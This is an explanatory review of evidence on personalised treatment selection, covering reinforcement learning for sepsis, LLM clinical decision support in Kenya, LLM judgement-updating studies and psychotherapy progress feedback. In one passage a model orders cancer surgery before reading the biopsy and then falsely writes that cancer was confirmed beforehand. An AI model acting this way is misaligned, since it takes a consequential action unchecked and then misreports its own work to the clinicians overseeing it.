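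The Trier system, described in *Working Towards the Development and Implementation of Precision Mental Healthcare* (Lutz, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020), makes a simple prediction of this kind before therapy starts. It takes up to 30 of a new patient's nearest neighbours and compares their average improvement by session ten under three strategies: solving problems, building motivation, or a mix of both. It recommends a strategy if the average improvement was at least 0.1 standard deviations larger than with each of the others.

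That margin is small for so few patients. Even if each strategy had its own 30 similar patients, two strategies would typically differ by about 0.26 standard deviations by chance, assuming outcomes vary by about one standard deviation. Therapists had also chosen the strategies themselves, so confounding by indication could affect the comparison. In a later trial with 377 patients, those whose therapists followed the recommendation did 0.2 standard deviations better than the usual-care group. But the therapists decided whether to follow it, and they may have done so more often with patients who were already doing well.

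A model can also predict outcomes well without helping anyone choose between treatments. *Machine Learning Model for Response to Internet-Delivered CBT vs Antidepressant Medication* (2025) tested this. The researchers trained a model on patients in internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy to predict how much their depression would change in four weeks. It used 27 predictors, such as initial depression and how much the patient expected treatment to help. The researchers then applied the model to therapy patients who were not in the training data and to 107 people taking antidepressants.

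The model explained 18.8% of the variation in outcome among the therapy patients and 17.9% among the antidepressant patients. It had mostly learned to predict who gets better on either treatment, and a clinician can't use that prognosis to choose between the two.

Some patients in each group were receiving both treatments, which would make the groups look more alike, so the researchers retrained the model on 181 patients who had only the therapy. The new model explained 19.3% of the variation for therapy alone and 10.8% for antidepressants alone, so its predictions appeared more specific to therapy. But the gap could easily be chance, because only 71 patients took antidepressants alone, which gives the 10.8% a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

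A stronger test uses data from a trial that randomised patients between the two treatments. By chance, some patients will have received the treatment the model would have recommended, and others the alternative. If the first group did better, the recommendations contain useful information. The 2025 study couldn't use this test because it recruited its two groups separately.

### Dynamic treatment regimes

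The methods described so far choose one treatment at a time, but a first treatment also affects what will work later. A dynamic treatment regime is a set of rules for choosing each treatment based on the patient's history. A simple example is "Start with drug B, and if the patient hasn't responded after eight weeks, add a second drug."

Q-learning finds the best regime by working backwards from the last decision. For two decisions, let H₁ be what the clinician knows at the start, A₁ the first treatment, H₂ everything known by the second decision (including A₁ and the response to it), A₂ the second treatment, and Y the final outcome, with higher values better.

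1. Estimate the outcome of each second treatment: Q₂(h₂, a₂) = E[Y | H₂ = h₂, A₂ = a₂].
2. For each history, choose the treatment with the highest value, and call that value V₂(h₂) = max Q₂(h₂, a₂).
3. Estimate the value of each first treatment, assuming that the best second treatment will follow: Q₁(h₁, a₁) = E[V₂(H₂) | H₁ = h₁, A₁ = a₁].
4. Choose the first treatment with the highest Q₁.

E[ ] means the average, and the vertical bar means "among patients with".

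In the invented example below, patients start on drug A or drug B. After eight weeks, those who have responded stay on their drug, and the others either switch to a different drug or augment (add a second drug to the first). The outcome is the chance of remission at week 16.

| | Start with A | Start with B |
|---|---|---|
| Respond by week 8 | 50% | 45% |
| Remission if they responded | 80% | 80% |
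| Remission if they didn't respond and switch | 30% | 25% |
| Remission if they didn't respond and augment | 20% | 50% |

Working backwards, the best choice for non-responders is to switch after A (30%) and to augment after B (50%). The first treatments then have these values:

- Start with A: 0.50 × 80% + 0.50 × 30% = 55%
- Start with B: 0.45 × 80% + 0.55 × 50% = 63.5%

Drug B is the better first treatment because adding another treatment to it works so well. A system that used only results from the first eight weeks would choose Drug A, because more patients get better on it by then.

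Real patients have too many different histories for a table, so researchers fit a regression at each step. For the second decision it might be:

Q₂ = b₀ + b₁ × severity + a × (c₀ + c₁ × severity)

Here a is 1 for switching and 0 for augmenting. The b terms are the prognosis with augmentation, and the c terms are the effect of switching instead. If c₀ is −6 and c₁ is 0.5, switching is better for patients with severity above 12. Only the c terms affect the choice, so a model could get the b terms exactly right, predict outcomes very well and still recommend the wrong treatment.

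The best data for Q-learning come from sequential randomised trials, which randomise patients at each decision. If 400 patients enter a trial based on the example above, 200 start on each drug. About 100 of those on A and 110 of those on B don't respond, and the trial randomises them between switching and augmenting. Because treatment is assigned at random at both decisions, the comparisons are free of confounding by indication.

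But the groups shrink quickly. The comparison after drug B would have 55 patients on each side, giving a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Patients may also refuse to have their second treatment chosen at random. In STAR*D, a large American depression trial, patients could rule out switching or augmenting, and too few accepted both for the trial to compare them well.

### The AI Clinician

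Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Intensive care doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels). They adjust the doses many times, and no trial could randomise every one. Researchers have therefore tried applying reinforcement learning to hospital records. In reinforcement learning, a computer learns which sequences of actions earn the most reward.

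Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, published the best-known of these systems in 2018. They trained it on 17,083 admissions at a Boston hospital, divided into four-hour blocks. It has four main parts:

- **States.** Software sorted the patients' measurements, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, into 750 clusters. A patient's state is the cluster they are in during a given block.
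- **Actions.** There are five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors, making 25 combinations.
- **Transitions.** The records show how often patients moved from one state to another after each action. The team left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
- **Reward.** A patient who was alive after 90 days earned +100, and one who had died earned −100.

The value of taking action a in state s is:

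Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

P is the chance of moving to state s′, R is the reward on arrival, V is the value of continuing from there, and γ is 0.99, which makes later rewards count slightly less. The computer starts with random actions, calculates their values, switches to the best action in each state, and repeats until the actions stop changing. The result is a policy, which lists one recommended action for each state.

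The team then tested the policy on 79,073 admissions to other American intensive care units. It recommended less fluid than doctors had given, and it would have put patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. If one ignores the small discount for later rewards, these scores correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. Cutting deaths by nearly two thirds by adjusting two familiar treatments would be very surprising, especially since the team notes that recent attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had all failed.

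### Testing a policy that nobody has followed

No doctor had treated those patients according to the AI Clinician, so its score is an estimate from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. This is called off-policy evaluation. The AI Clinician team used a form of importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. Gottesman and colleagues give the basic formula:

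V = (1/N) × Σ wₙRₙ

N is the number of patients, Rₙ is patient n's total reward, and wₙ is that patient's weight. For each decision, the new policy's probability of the action taken is divided by the doctors' probability of it, and the weight is the product of these ratios.

Suppose the new policy always recommends one action, and doctors choose that action half the time. Each match multiplies the patient's weight by 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, so a patient with three decisions that all match has a weight of 8. A single mismatch makes the weight zero. The average stay in the data that Gottesman and colleagues used had 13 decisions. Over a stay of that length, only about one patient in 8,192 would match at every decision, and that patient would have a weight of 8,192.

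Gottesman and colleagues, who included three members of the AI Clinician team, showed how severe this problem can be. They built a similar model on 19,275 sepsis patients and tested it on 3,855 of them. On average, only 25 patients had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged 3.7 blocks. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common action left only 167 patients with a weight above zero.

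With one estimation method, never giving fluids or vasopressors looked like the best policy. Only untreated patients matched this policy, and doctors had left them untreated because they were less ill. The learned policies also tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. These patients often die despite aggressive treatment, and the data included almost none who had gone without it, so the data provided no evidence that doing nothing was worse.

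The AI Clinician team reduced the problem of zero weights by giving the recommended action a probability of 99% and splitting the remaining 1% among the other actions. They also used a weighted version of the formula, which gives steadier estimates but adds some bias. Even with these changes, a patient whose treatment differed from the recommendation counts for very little.

As further evidence, the team reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own policy, but also for policies of random doses and no treatment. Sicker patients get much larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that rarely recommends the largest doses will seem to match the survivors' treatment. *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* mentions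 a similar result for another fluid-dosing algorithm and adds that its usefulness remains limited without prospective studies.

Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician in 2019, partly because a policy of giving no drugs also seemed to beat the doctors. The system's developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the no-drug estimate counts only the healthiest patients, but argued that the AI Clinician can't share this bias because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. That is a good answer to the claim that the system simply favours doing nothing, but it doesn't rule out other differences between patients whose treatment matched the system's recommendations and those whose treatment didn't.

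The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. The team offers this as evidence of safety, but in the other 237 states, nearly a third, doctors had chosen it at most 5% of the time. In a simulation of the doctors' own decisions, the model predicted mortality of 22.47%, compared with the actual 22.5%. This shows that the model can reproduce outcomes under the doctors' decisions, but not that it can predict outcomes under a different policy. The team stresses that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needed prospective testing.

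### Later work on learning from records

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) found another way for confounding to enter. Using Korean registry data on 44,894 stroke patients, Rhee trained policies to choose drugs that prevent blood clots, with a reward based mainly on disability three months later. One policy seemed to do better than the doctors by 0.0101, a small gain that chance would produce only about twice in 10,000 tries.

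Disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee therefore predicted each patient's outcomes from their condition at admission and rewarded the policy only for doing better than predicted. The gain fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain. Rhee estimates that this correction may also remove up to 27% of any real treatment effect, but allowing for that would raise the gain only to about 0.0034.

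Rhee also found that the values a policy learned during training were 5 to 131 times higher than those from a separate evaluation. This may be partly because an algorithm that always picks the highest of many uncertain estimates will often pick one that is too high by chance. These results come from one registry, and Rhee works for a medical AI company.

Hospital records may also contain too little variety in treatment for a system to learn from. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports preliminary results in which adding doctors' actions to a model of sepsis did not significantly improve its predictions of how the illness would develop. If doctors treat similar patients in similar ways, the records can't show what a different treatment would have done.

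*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a treatment's effectiveness and safety don't necessarily improve together, so a policy can get a good overall score and still be dangerous. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require stronger evidence. By that standard, a vasopressor dose needs much stronger evidence than a suggestion that a therapist ask about motivation.

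Researchers have also used the AI Clinician to study how clinicians respond to its advice, which is a separate question from whether the advice is good. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes an interface built around the system, and *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used its dose suggestions in 24 patient scenarios.

### Goals in behavioural therapy for autism

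A system can also learn to copy clinicians. It then doesn't need to estimate treatment effects, but its advice is unlikely to be better than the decisions it learned from. Researchers have tried this in applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic children that breaks skills such as naming objects or making requests into small goals.

*Machine learning-based ABA treatment recommendation and personalization for autism spectrum disorder* (Kohli, Kar and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 29 children aged two to six. Their parents delivered applied behaviour analysis (ABA) at home, with online training from therapists. For each child, one program found the three most similar children by age, sex and assessment scores, and recommended the goals that therapists had set for those three. Another used collaborative filtering, the method that online shops use to recommend products from the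 choices of similar customers.

The recommendations agreed with the therapists' own plans 82 to 84% of the time. But many of the children were working on the same broad skills, so a program that suggested the most common goals for every child might also have scored well.

In six months, the children mastered 90% of the specific skills that the similar-children method recommended and 58% of those that collaborative filtering recommended. But the children were following their therapists' plans, and there was no control group. A program could also score well by recommending easy goals. The study therefore can't show that children would learn more if therapists followed the software.

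The model in *Machine learning determination of applied behavioral analysis treatment plan type* (Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues, 2023) used intake forms from 359 patients to predict whether a patient should have a focused plan of 10 to 20 hours of therapy a week or a comprehensive one of 20 to 40. On 71 patients kept aside for testing, it matched the actual plan for 57 (80%). Always choosing the focused plan would have matched the actual plan for 52 (73%).

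In ten of the 14 errors, the model recommended the comprehensive plan for a patient who had received the focused one. The researchers, who all worked for the company that provided the therapy, Forta, consider these errors fairly harmless because the patient would still benefit from therapy. But the extra hours take up families' time and money, and they occupy therapists who are already in short supply. The correct answer for each patient was defined as the number of hours that a behaviour analyst had prescribed and an insurer had authorised, so the model may have learned what insurers will pay for as well as what patients need.

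## Can language models revise a treatment plan as a case develops?

A large language model can suggest a change of treatment without anyone first writing rules for the disease or training a predictor on past patients' outcomes. But researchers have only recently started to measure whether its advice changes correctly as new information comes in.

### How a model connects to the record

Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and diagnose and prescribe on their own. The second version of the tool works like this:

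1. The officer types notes into the electronic record as usual. At key points, such as entering a diagnosis or a treatment, the record software contacts the model automatically, as *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes.
2. The software sends everything the officer has entered, minus names and other identifiers, together with fixed instructions. These set out the model's role, point it to Kenyan treatment guidelines, define minor and critical problems, and give a few worked examples.
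3. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, returns comments and a colour: green for no problem, yellow for a minor one, red for a critical one.
4. The officer can copy the suggestions into the notes, change them or ignore them.

GPT-4o writes a new paragraph for each case, so one tool can cover almost any condition, but clinicians have to review a large sample of its answers by hand to learn its error rate. A fixed rule gives the same warning every time, and developers can check a trained predictor like the Karolinska tool against former patients' outcomes.

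*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports invented or inaccurate content in 50 (3.4%) of 1,469 consultations that used the first version of AI Consult. In one case, the model interpreted "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". A fixed rule can't make this kind of mistake because it doesn't process notes.

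Developers often give the model reference material. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, built a diabetes assistant on GPT-5.1. Ordinary code first calculates figures such as average glucose and the share of readings in the healthy range. A search program then finds relevant passages in a library of guidelines. The model receives these figures and passages, along with glucose graphs, a patient profile and a question. Diabetes clinicians who didn't know the source of each answer rated the assistant's answers 4.37 out of 5 on average and their colleagues' answers 3.58. But the developers had told the assistant not to recommend starting a drug or changing a dose, so the ratings reflect how well it explains things.

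### Updating a judgement

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, October 2026) reports a direct test using the records of 2,000 intensive care patients. Half later needed a ventilator, and the other half, matched for age, sex and unit, did not. At up to four points in the first day, a model estimated the chance that the patient would go on a ventilator within 24 hours. After the first estimate, it made each one twice, once from the current measurements alone and once with its own previous assessment added.

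The researchers then compared both estimates with what happened. Suppose the model estimates a patient's risk of needing a ventilator at 40% from the measurements alone and at 55% when it also has its earlier assessment. If the patient never needs one, the earlier assessment has added 15 percentage points of error.

For the main model, Qwen3-8B, the earlier assessment made the estimate worse in 46% of cases, better in 30% and no different in 24%. It raised the estimated risk by 9.5 points on average. That increase alone would make more estimates worse than better, because fewer than half were made within a day before a patient went on a ventilator. Average error also rose in the other seven models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and MedGemma families, though in some by less than a point. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern when predicting vasopressor use in a second group of 2,000 patients.

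Two further experiments with Qwen3-8B separated the causes. In one, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's measurements the same and changed only the number given to the model as its previous estimate. Raising that number from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points.

In the other, they kept the earlier assessment the same and invented new breathing measurements, some worse and some better.

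| Size of change | Breaths per minute | Blood oxygen (percentage points) | Extra oxygen (litres per minute) | Rise in estimated risk if worse | Fall in estimated risk if better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 | 1 | 16.4 points | 11.7 points |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 | 2 | 30.9 points | 18.7 points |
| Strong | 14 | 7 | 4 | 45.2 points | 25.6 points |

The model's risk estimates usually moved in the right direction, but they moved further on bad news than on good. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a risk of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. After the researchers allowed for that, the model responded slightly more to good news when the change was subtle, but it still responded more to bad news when the change was moderate or strong. The test's design may explain some of the remaining difference, because blood oxygen can't go above 100%, so a patient at 97% can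 lose seven points but gain only three.

Telling the model to assess the current evidence first made no clear difference to its accuracy, and warning it that the earlier assessment might be wrong made its errors slightly larger. A check outside the model worked better, keeping the revised estimate only if the patient's measurements had, on balance, clearly moved in the same direction. This reduced the share of changed estimates that were harmful from 60% to 47%, but it discarded the earlier assessment in 94% of cases, and the result was no more accurate than never using that assessment.

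These predictions are weak to begin with. Given one patient who would soon need a ventilator and one who wouldn't, Qwen3-8B ranked the first as higher risk only about 55% of the time. All eight models are also small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, so the findings apply more to models of that kind than to the strongest ones.

### When nothing changes

A model that relies too heavily on its earlier estimates could show something like therapeutic inertia. If it wrote in week one that a drug was likely to work, it might reread that note in week six and be too slow to conclude that the drug hadn't worked. A model that responds too weakly to signs of improvement could instead be slow to suggest reducing a treatment that the patient no longer needs.

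Patients who aren't improving are harder still for a model, because the sign that their treatment has failed is often a lack of change. When Zeng and Zhang gave the model the same measurements again, its estimate stayed the same in 97% of cases. That is the right response over a few hours in intensive care. But if a woman's depression score has only gone from 17 to 16 in six weeks, the lack of change suggests that her treatment isn't working, and the study didn't test whether models can recognize this. Separate software could compare her progress with an expected recovery curve and alert the model that she is not on track.

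### Newer models and longer cases

*Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models on 40 real hospital histories, half of them cancer cases that ran over several admissions. At each of 240 decision points, the model received the record up to that moment, but not its own earlier answers. It had to pick out the relevant evidence, describe the patient's current state and propose the next actions. Twenty physicians had reviewed the reference answers.

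The scores below are F1 scores, which fall when a model leaves out a correct item or adds a wrong one. If six actions are correct and a model lists ten, including three of those six, it scores 37.5%.

| Model | Evidence | Patient's state | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 27.9% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 23.6% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47.3% | 20.5% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 37.3% | 16.3% | 13.5% |
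| Kimi K3 | 63.4% | 23.3% | 11.8% |
| Median of 12 models | 48.4% | 17.7% | 11.8% |

The models were much better at finding evidence than at using it. Even after picking out a relevant finding, they failed 74 to 91% of the time to make the change that should have followed.

The models were also inconsistent. The typical model's later answers left out about 38% of the evidence it had correctly identified earlier. The models couldn't see their earlier answers, so the tendency to stick to them, which Zeng and Zhang measured, can't be the reason. Developers therefore have to choose between showing a model its old answer, which it may stick to too closely, and hiding that answer, in which case the model may contradict itself.

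The low scores partly reflect strict marking. Three physicians who worked through 50 of the decision points under the same conditions beat the average model by a large margin, 19 percentage points, on next actions. But if the models did about as well on those 50 as on the full set, the physicians themselves scored only around 31%.

In a second test, four of the models managed ten simulated cases by giving one order at a time. Only 11% of their actions moved a case to its next stage. In one case, GPT-5.6 Terra ordered cancer surgery before reading the biopsy report, and afterwards wrote that cancer had been confirmed before the surgery. An error like this is most dangerous in software that acts without a clinician approving each step.

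### Cancer treatment plans

Models do better when the task is to write a first plan. In *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, further on medical text and taught it to search current guidelines as it writes. Five oncologists rated its plans and human oncologists' plans for 79 patients without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale, the model's plans scored 4.09 for correctness and the oncologists' plans scored 4.11, and both scored 4.22 for safety. The model's plans were more complete, perhaps because the human plans came from ordinary clinic notes. But all the plans were for a patient's first visits to an oncologist, so the study didn't test whether the model can tell when a plan needs changing.

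*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose, from their first tests to follow-up. The researchers scored 30 models against a checklist for each patient. GPT-5.1 scored 94.3 out of 100 for decision quality in the treatment phase and 82.0 in follow-up. The best score for managing side effects, which may require doctors to change a plan midway, was 83.9, by GPT-5.6-Luna.

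GPT-5.1 scored only 13.8% for next actions in the tests by Ding and colleagues. The diseases and tasks differed, but much of the gap between the two scores probably comes from how the answers were marked, so neither score is a good measure of how often the model would be right in a clinic.

The models left out required decisions more often than they got them wrong. In the treatment phase they left out 19% of the required decisions and got 3% wrong, and in follow-up they left out 30% and got 1% wrong. A clinician checking such a plan therefore has to notice what is missing, which is harder than spotting a wrong drug.

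The wording of the question also affected the models' answers. All 30 models made worse decisions when the request was broad, with a median drop of 10.5 points. A detailed checklist raised decision quality by a median of 2.2 points, but 28 of the 30 models then made more claims that the record didn't support. One answer recommended interrupting radiotherapy without establishing that the patient was still having it. A doctor who hasn't noticed that a treatment is failing is unlikely to ask a detailed question about it, so the software may have to submit one automatically.

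### What the record leaves out

The best result for language models revising treatment plans comes from AMIE, a Google research system built on Gemini models. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, trained actors played patients in three text chats, usually about two days apart, with new information in each. They went through each case once with AMIE and once with a primary care physician. According to Nature Asia, AMIE reasoned about the patients' care as well as the physicians did, and its treatments and tests were more precise. The researchers say it needs more work before clinical use.

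Real patients and records often don't provide the relevant facts as readily as an actor with a script. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* that models are weakest in this situation. Their paper, published in July, draws on existing studies rather than a new experiment, and eight of its thirteen authors work for the company Atman Labs. In one test they cite, which used 1,000 simulated headache consultations, models recognised that they couldn't yet decide in 13.8% of cases when they had only 20% of the patient's history, compared with 5.2% when they had the full history. In another study they cite, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of written cases, but in fewer than 34.5% when members of the public described the problem themselves.

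Sivanathan and colleagues write about software that assesses patients with little or no clinician involvement, and they explicitly exclude tools that advise clinicians. But missing information is a problem for those tools too. In the opening example, even a model that knew the guidelines perfectly could have recommended a higher dose without a record of the skipped tablets.

### The Kenyan trial

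The largest test of such a tool in ordinary care is a cluster-randomised trial of AI Consult in 16 Penda clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to use the tool and 51 to use the same record system without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and researchers telephoned them after 3 and 14 days. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

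Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit.

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool but the adjusted odds were lower, possibly because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at Pipeline they saw 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison would make the tool look less effective than it was. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is the adjusted figure.

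Failure was so rare that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. The team planned it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, or about 90 failures in one group of 4,500 and 45 in the other. On similar assumptions, detecting a fall to 1.5% would take roughly 32,000 patients, and a fall to 1.75% roughly 138,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

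The clearest benefits were in process outcomes. The physician panel rated 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were each about 70% higher with the tool. But the panel judged written records, and officers could copy the tool's suggestions into them, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure.

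The trial also provides little evidence about revising a plan over time. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and follow-up lasted two weeks. The tool commented on what the officer entered during each visit to catch mistakes at the time, and it wasn't meant to detect that a drug started three months earlier wasn't working.

### Whether to use it more widely

The case for wider use starts with the shortage of doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the OECD countries, and many clinical officers have no senior colleague to ask. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, excluding the other costs of running the system, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The trial's reviewers linked no serious harm to the tool.

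Some benefits would also not show up in a 14-day trial. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. She would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful. Mateen, who works for PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, wants to take the tool to health systems around the world.

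Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon and AI researcher who wasn't involved, warns that bad advice from such systems could lead to grave errors. In the trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. In the review of the first version, Agweyu and colleagues found potentially harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and clinicians at least partly adopted it in 67. The tool helped to reduce a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 consultations, which is not a comfortable margin over 67, although the reviewers found no patient who had come to harm.

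The trial also took place in one private urban network that already audited its clinicians' work. A clinic with lower standards might gain more from the tool or be worse at catching its mistakes. Newer models will probably give better advice than GPT-4o, but the trial can't show how much better, or whether patients would benefit.

The evidence supports using AI Consult cautiously where senior advice is scarce, if someone keeps checking its output. It doesn't yet support telling patients they will get better sooner. A trial in people with a long-term condition could need far fewer than 139,000 patients, because every patient would contribute a measurement. For example, about 1,200 patients would be enough to detect a 3-point difference in blood pressure, if readings had a standard deviation of 15 points and clustering reduced precision as much as the Kenyan team assumed.

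## Do psychotherapy patients do better when therapists are told that progress has stalled?

On average they do, but the benefit is small. It may be larger when therapists also get help deciding what to change, though fewer studies have tested that.

### The average effect

The largest meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) is *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021), which combined 58 studies with 21,699 patients. Patients whose therapists received progress feedback improved more than other patients (*d* = 0.15). If half of patients would recover without feedback, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 56%, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Therapists would have to use feedback with about 17 patients for one more to recover.

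*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems in Treatment* (Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues, 2022) included only randomised trials and found almost the same effect, 0.14, across 30 trials with 13,807 participants.

A therapist has little reason to change anything for a patient who is doing well, so most of the benefit should go to patients who are not on track. Rognstad and colleagues found a larger effect in these patients, 0.29. The 2021 meta-analysis found only 0.17, or 0.20 when it excluded non-randomised studies. Both estimates are imprecise enough that they don't really conflict.

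In the 2021 meta-analysis, the effect on patients who were not on track depended much more on what the therapist received.

| What the therapist received | Studies | Effect (*d*) | Extra patients doing well, per 100 not on track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 5 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Scores compared with an expected recovery curve | 16 | 0.12 | 4 |
| The same comparison plus clinical support tools | 6 | 0.36 | 13 |

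The last column is based on the assumption that 30 in 100 would have done well without feedback. If a third of a clinic's patients go off track, as at Trier, 13 extra successes per 100 off-track patients amount to four or five per 100 patients treated.

These rows come from different studies, which were not randomly assigned a type of feedback. Many of the studies with support tools used tools from Lambert's group, so something else about those clinics or researchers may explain the tools' apparent benefit. Rognstad and colleagues could include only two trials with such tools and found no clear advantage.

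The evidence on other outcomes is weaker. About 20.9% of patients dropped out with feedback and 24.5% without it, but these figures include people who left the study as well as people who left therapy, and in the randomised trials alone the difference could be due to chance. The difference in how many patients got worse (4.6% with feedback and 5.4% without) could also be due to chance. Feedback didn't shorten treatment. Only four studies measured symptoms a month or more after treatment ended, which is too few to show whether the benefit lasts.

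Feedback may also help less when patients are most severely ill. The average effect was 0.21 in mild cases and 0.06 in severe ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In their 2024 review, de Jong and colleagues add that some studies of inpatients with personality disorders and patients with severe mood disorders found no benefit, and sometimes possible harm.

### Why the estimates fell

Early studies of feedback found larger effects than later ones. In the 2021 meta-analysis, the effect was on average 0.02 smaller for each year after 2001. That is 0.2 over ten years, which is more than the overall average effect.

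Part of the explanation is who did the research. Lambert's group published influential reviews in 2003 and 2010 that pooled only its own studies. When de Jong and colleagues restricted their analysis to the studies in the group's 2018 review, the effect in patients not on track rose from 0.17 to 0.36. Effects were also about twice as large in American studies (0.23) as elsewhere (0.11), so the average would tend to fall as European teams added studies. Differences in training and health systems may explain this, but nobody has shown which ones matter.

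The choice of outcome measure probably affects the results too. Many trials use the same questionnaire to produce the feedback and to judge whether it worked. Patients who go over the form with a therapist every week may start to give more hopeful answers, and the therapy may concentrate on the topics on the form. Studies that used the feedback questionnaire as the outcome found an effect of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for studies with a separate measure.

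That comparison is between different studies, but a similar gap appears within the same ones. Trials of the Partners for Change Outcome Management System, which collects brief ratings at each session, found an effect of 0.35 on the system's own scale and 0.15 on other questionnaires. The true benefit may therefore be closer to 0.08 than to 0.15. At 0.08, about three more patients in every 100 would recover, instead of six.

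The trials may also underestimate what feedback could do, because many therapists ignore it. In one Dutch trial described in the 2021 meta-analysis, only half of the therapists actively used the reports, and feedback helped only those therapists' patients. Rognstad and colleagues suspect that low use of feedback reduced the benefit found in many trials. But therapists who choose to read the reports may be more attentive in other ways, so their patients' better results don't show what would happen if all therapists read them.

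Weak study methods don't seem to explain the benefit. The effect rose slightly, to 0.18, when the 2021 analysis excluded non-randomised studies. Missing results are harder to rule out as an explanation. Rognstad and colleagues found 39 trials, but eight did not report outcomes in a usable form, and the team's tests showed signs that small trials with disappointing results may be missing. The 2021 analysis found no such signs.

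### Warnings in routine care

Delgadillo and colleagues (2018), in *Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety*, randomised 79 therapists, who treated 2,233 patients in eight National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England. For half of the therapists, a computer flagged patients who were not on track and prompted the therapist to discuss them with a supervisor. Patients on the waiting list went to whichever therapist was free next, which is not quite random but leaves little room for choosing easy cases.

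Patients who went off track ended treatment less depressed if their therapist received the warnings (*d* = 0.23, or roughly one point on the PHQ-9). This is a small difference for an individual patient, but the treatments were short, many of them fewer than eight sessions, and a warning followed by a conversation with a supervisor takes little effort.

The therapists who received warnings had also learned how to deal with obstacles to improvement, so this result can't be credited to the warnings alone. Everyone knew who had the system, and the same two questionnaires were used to trigger the warnings and measure the outcome.

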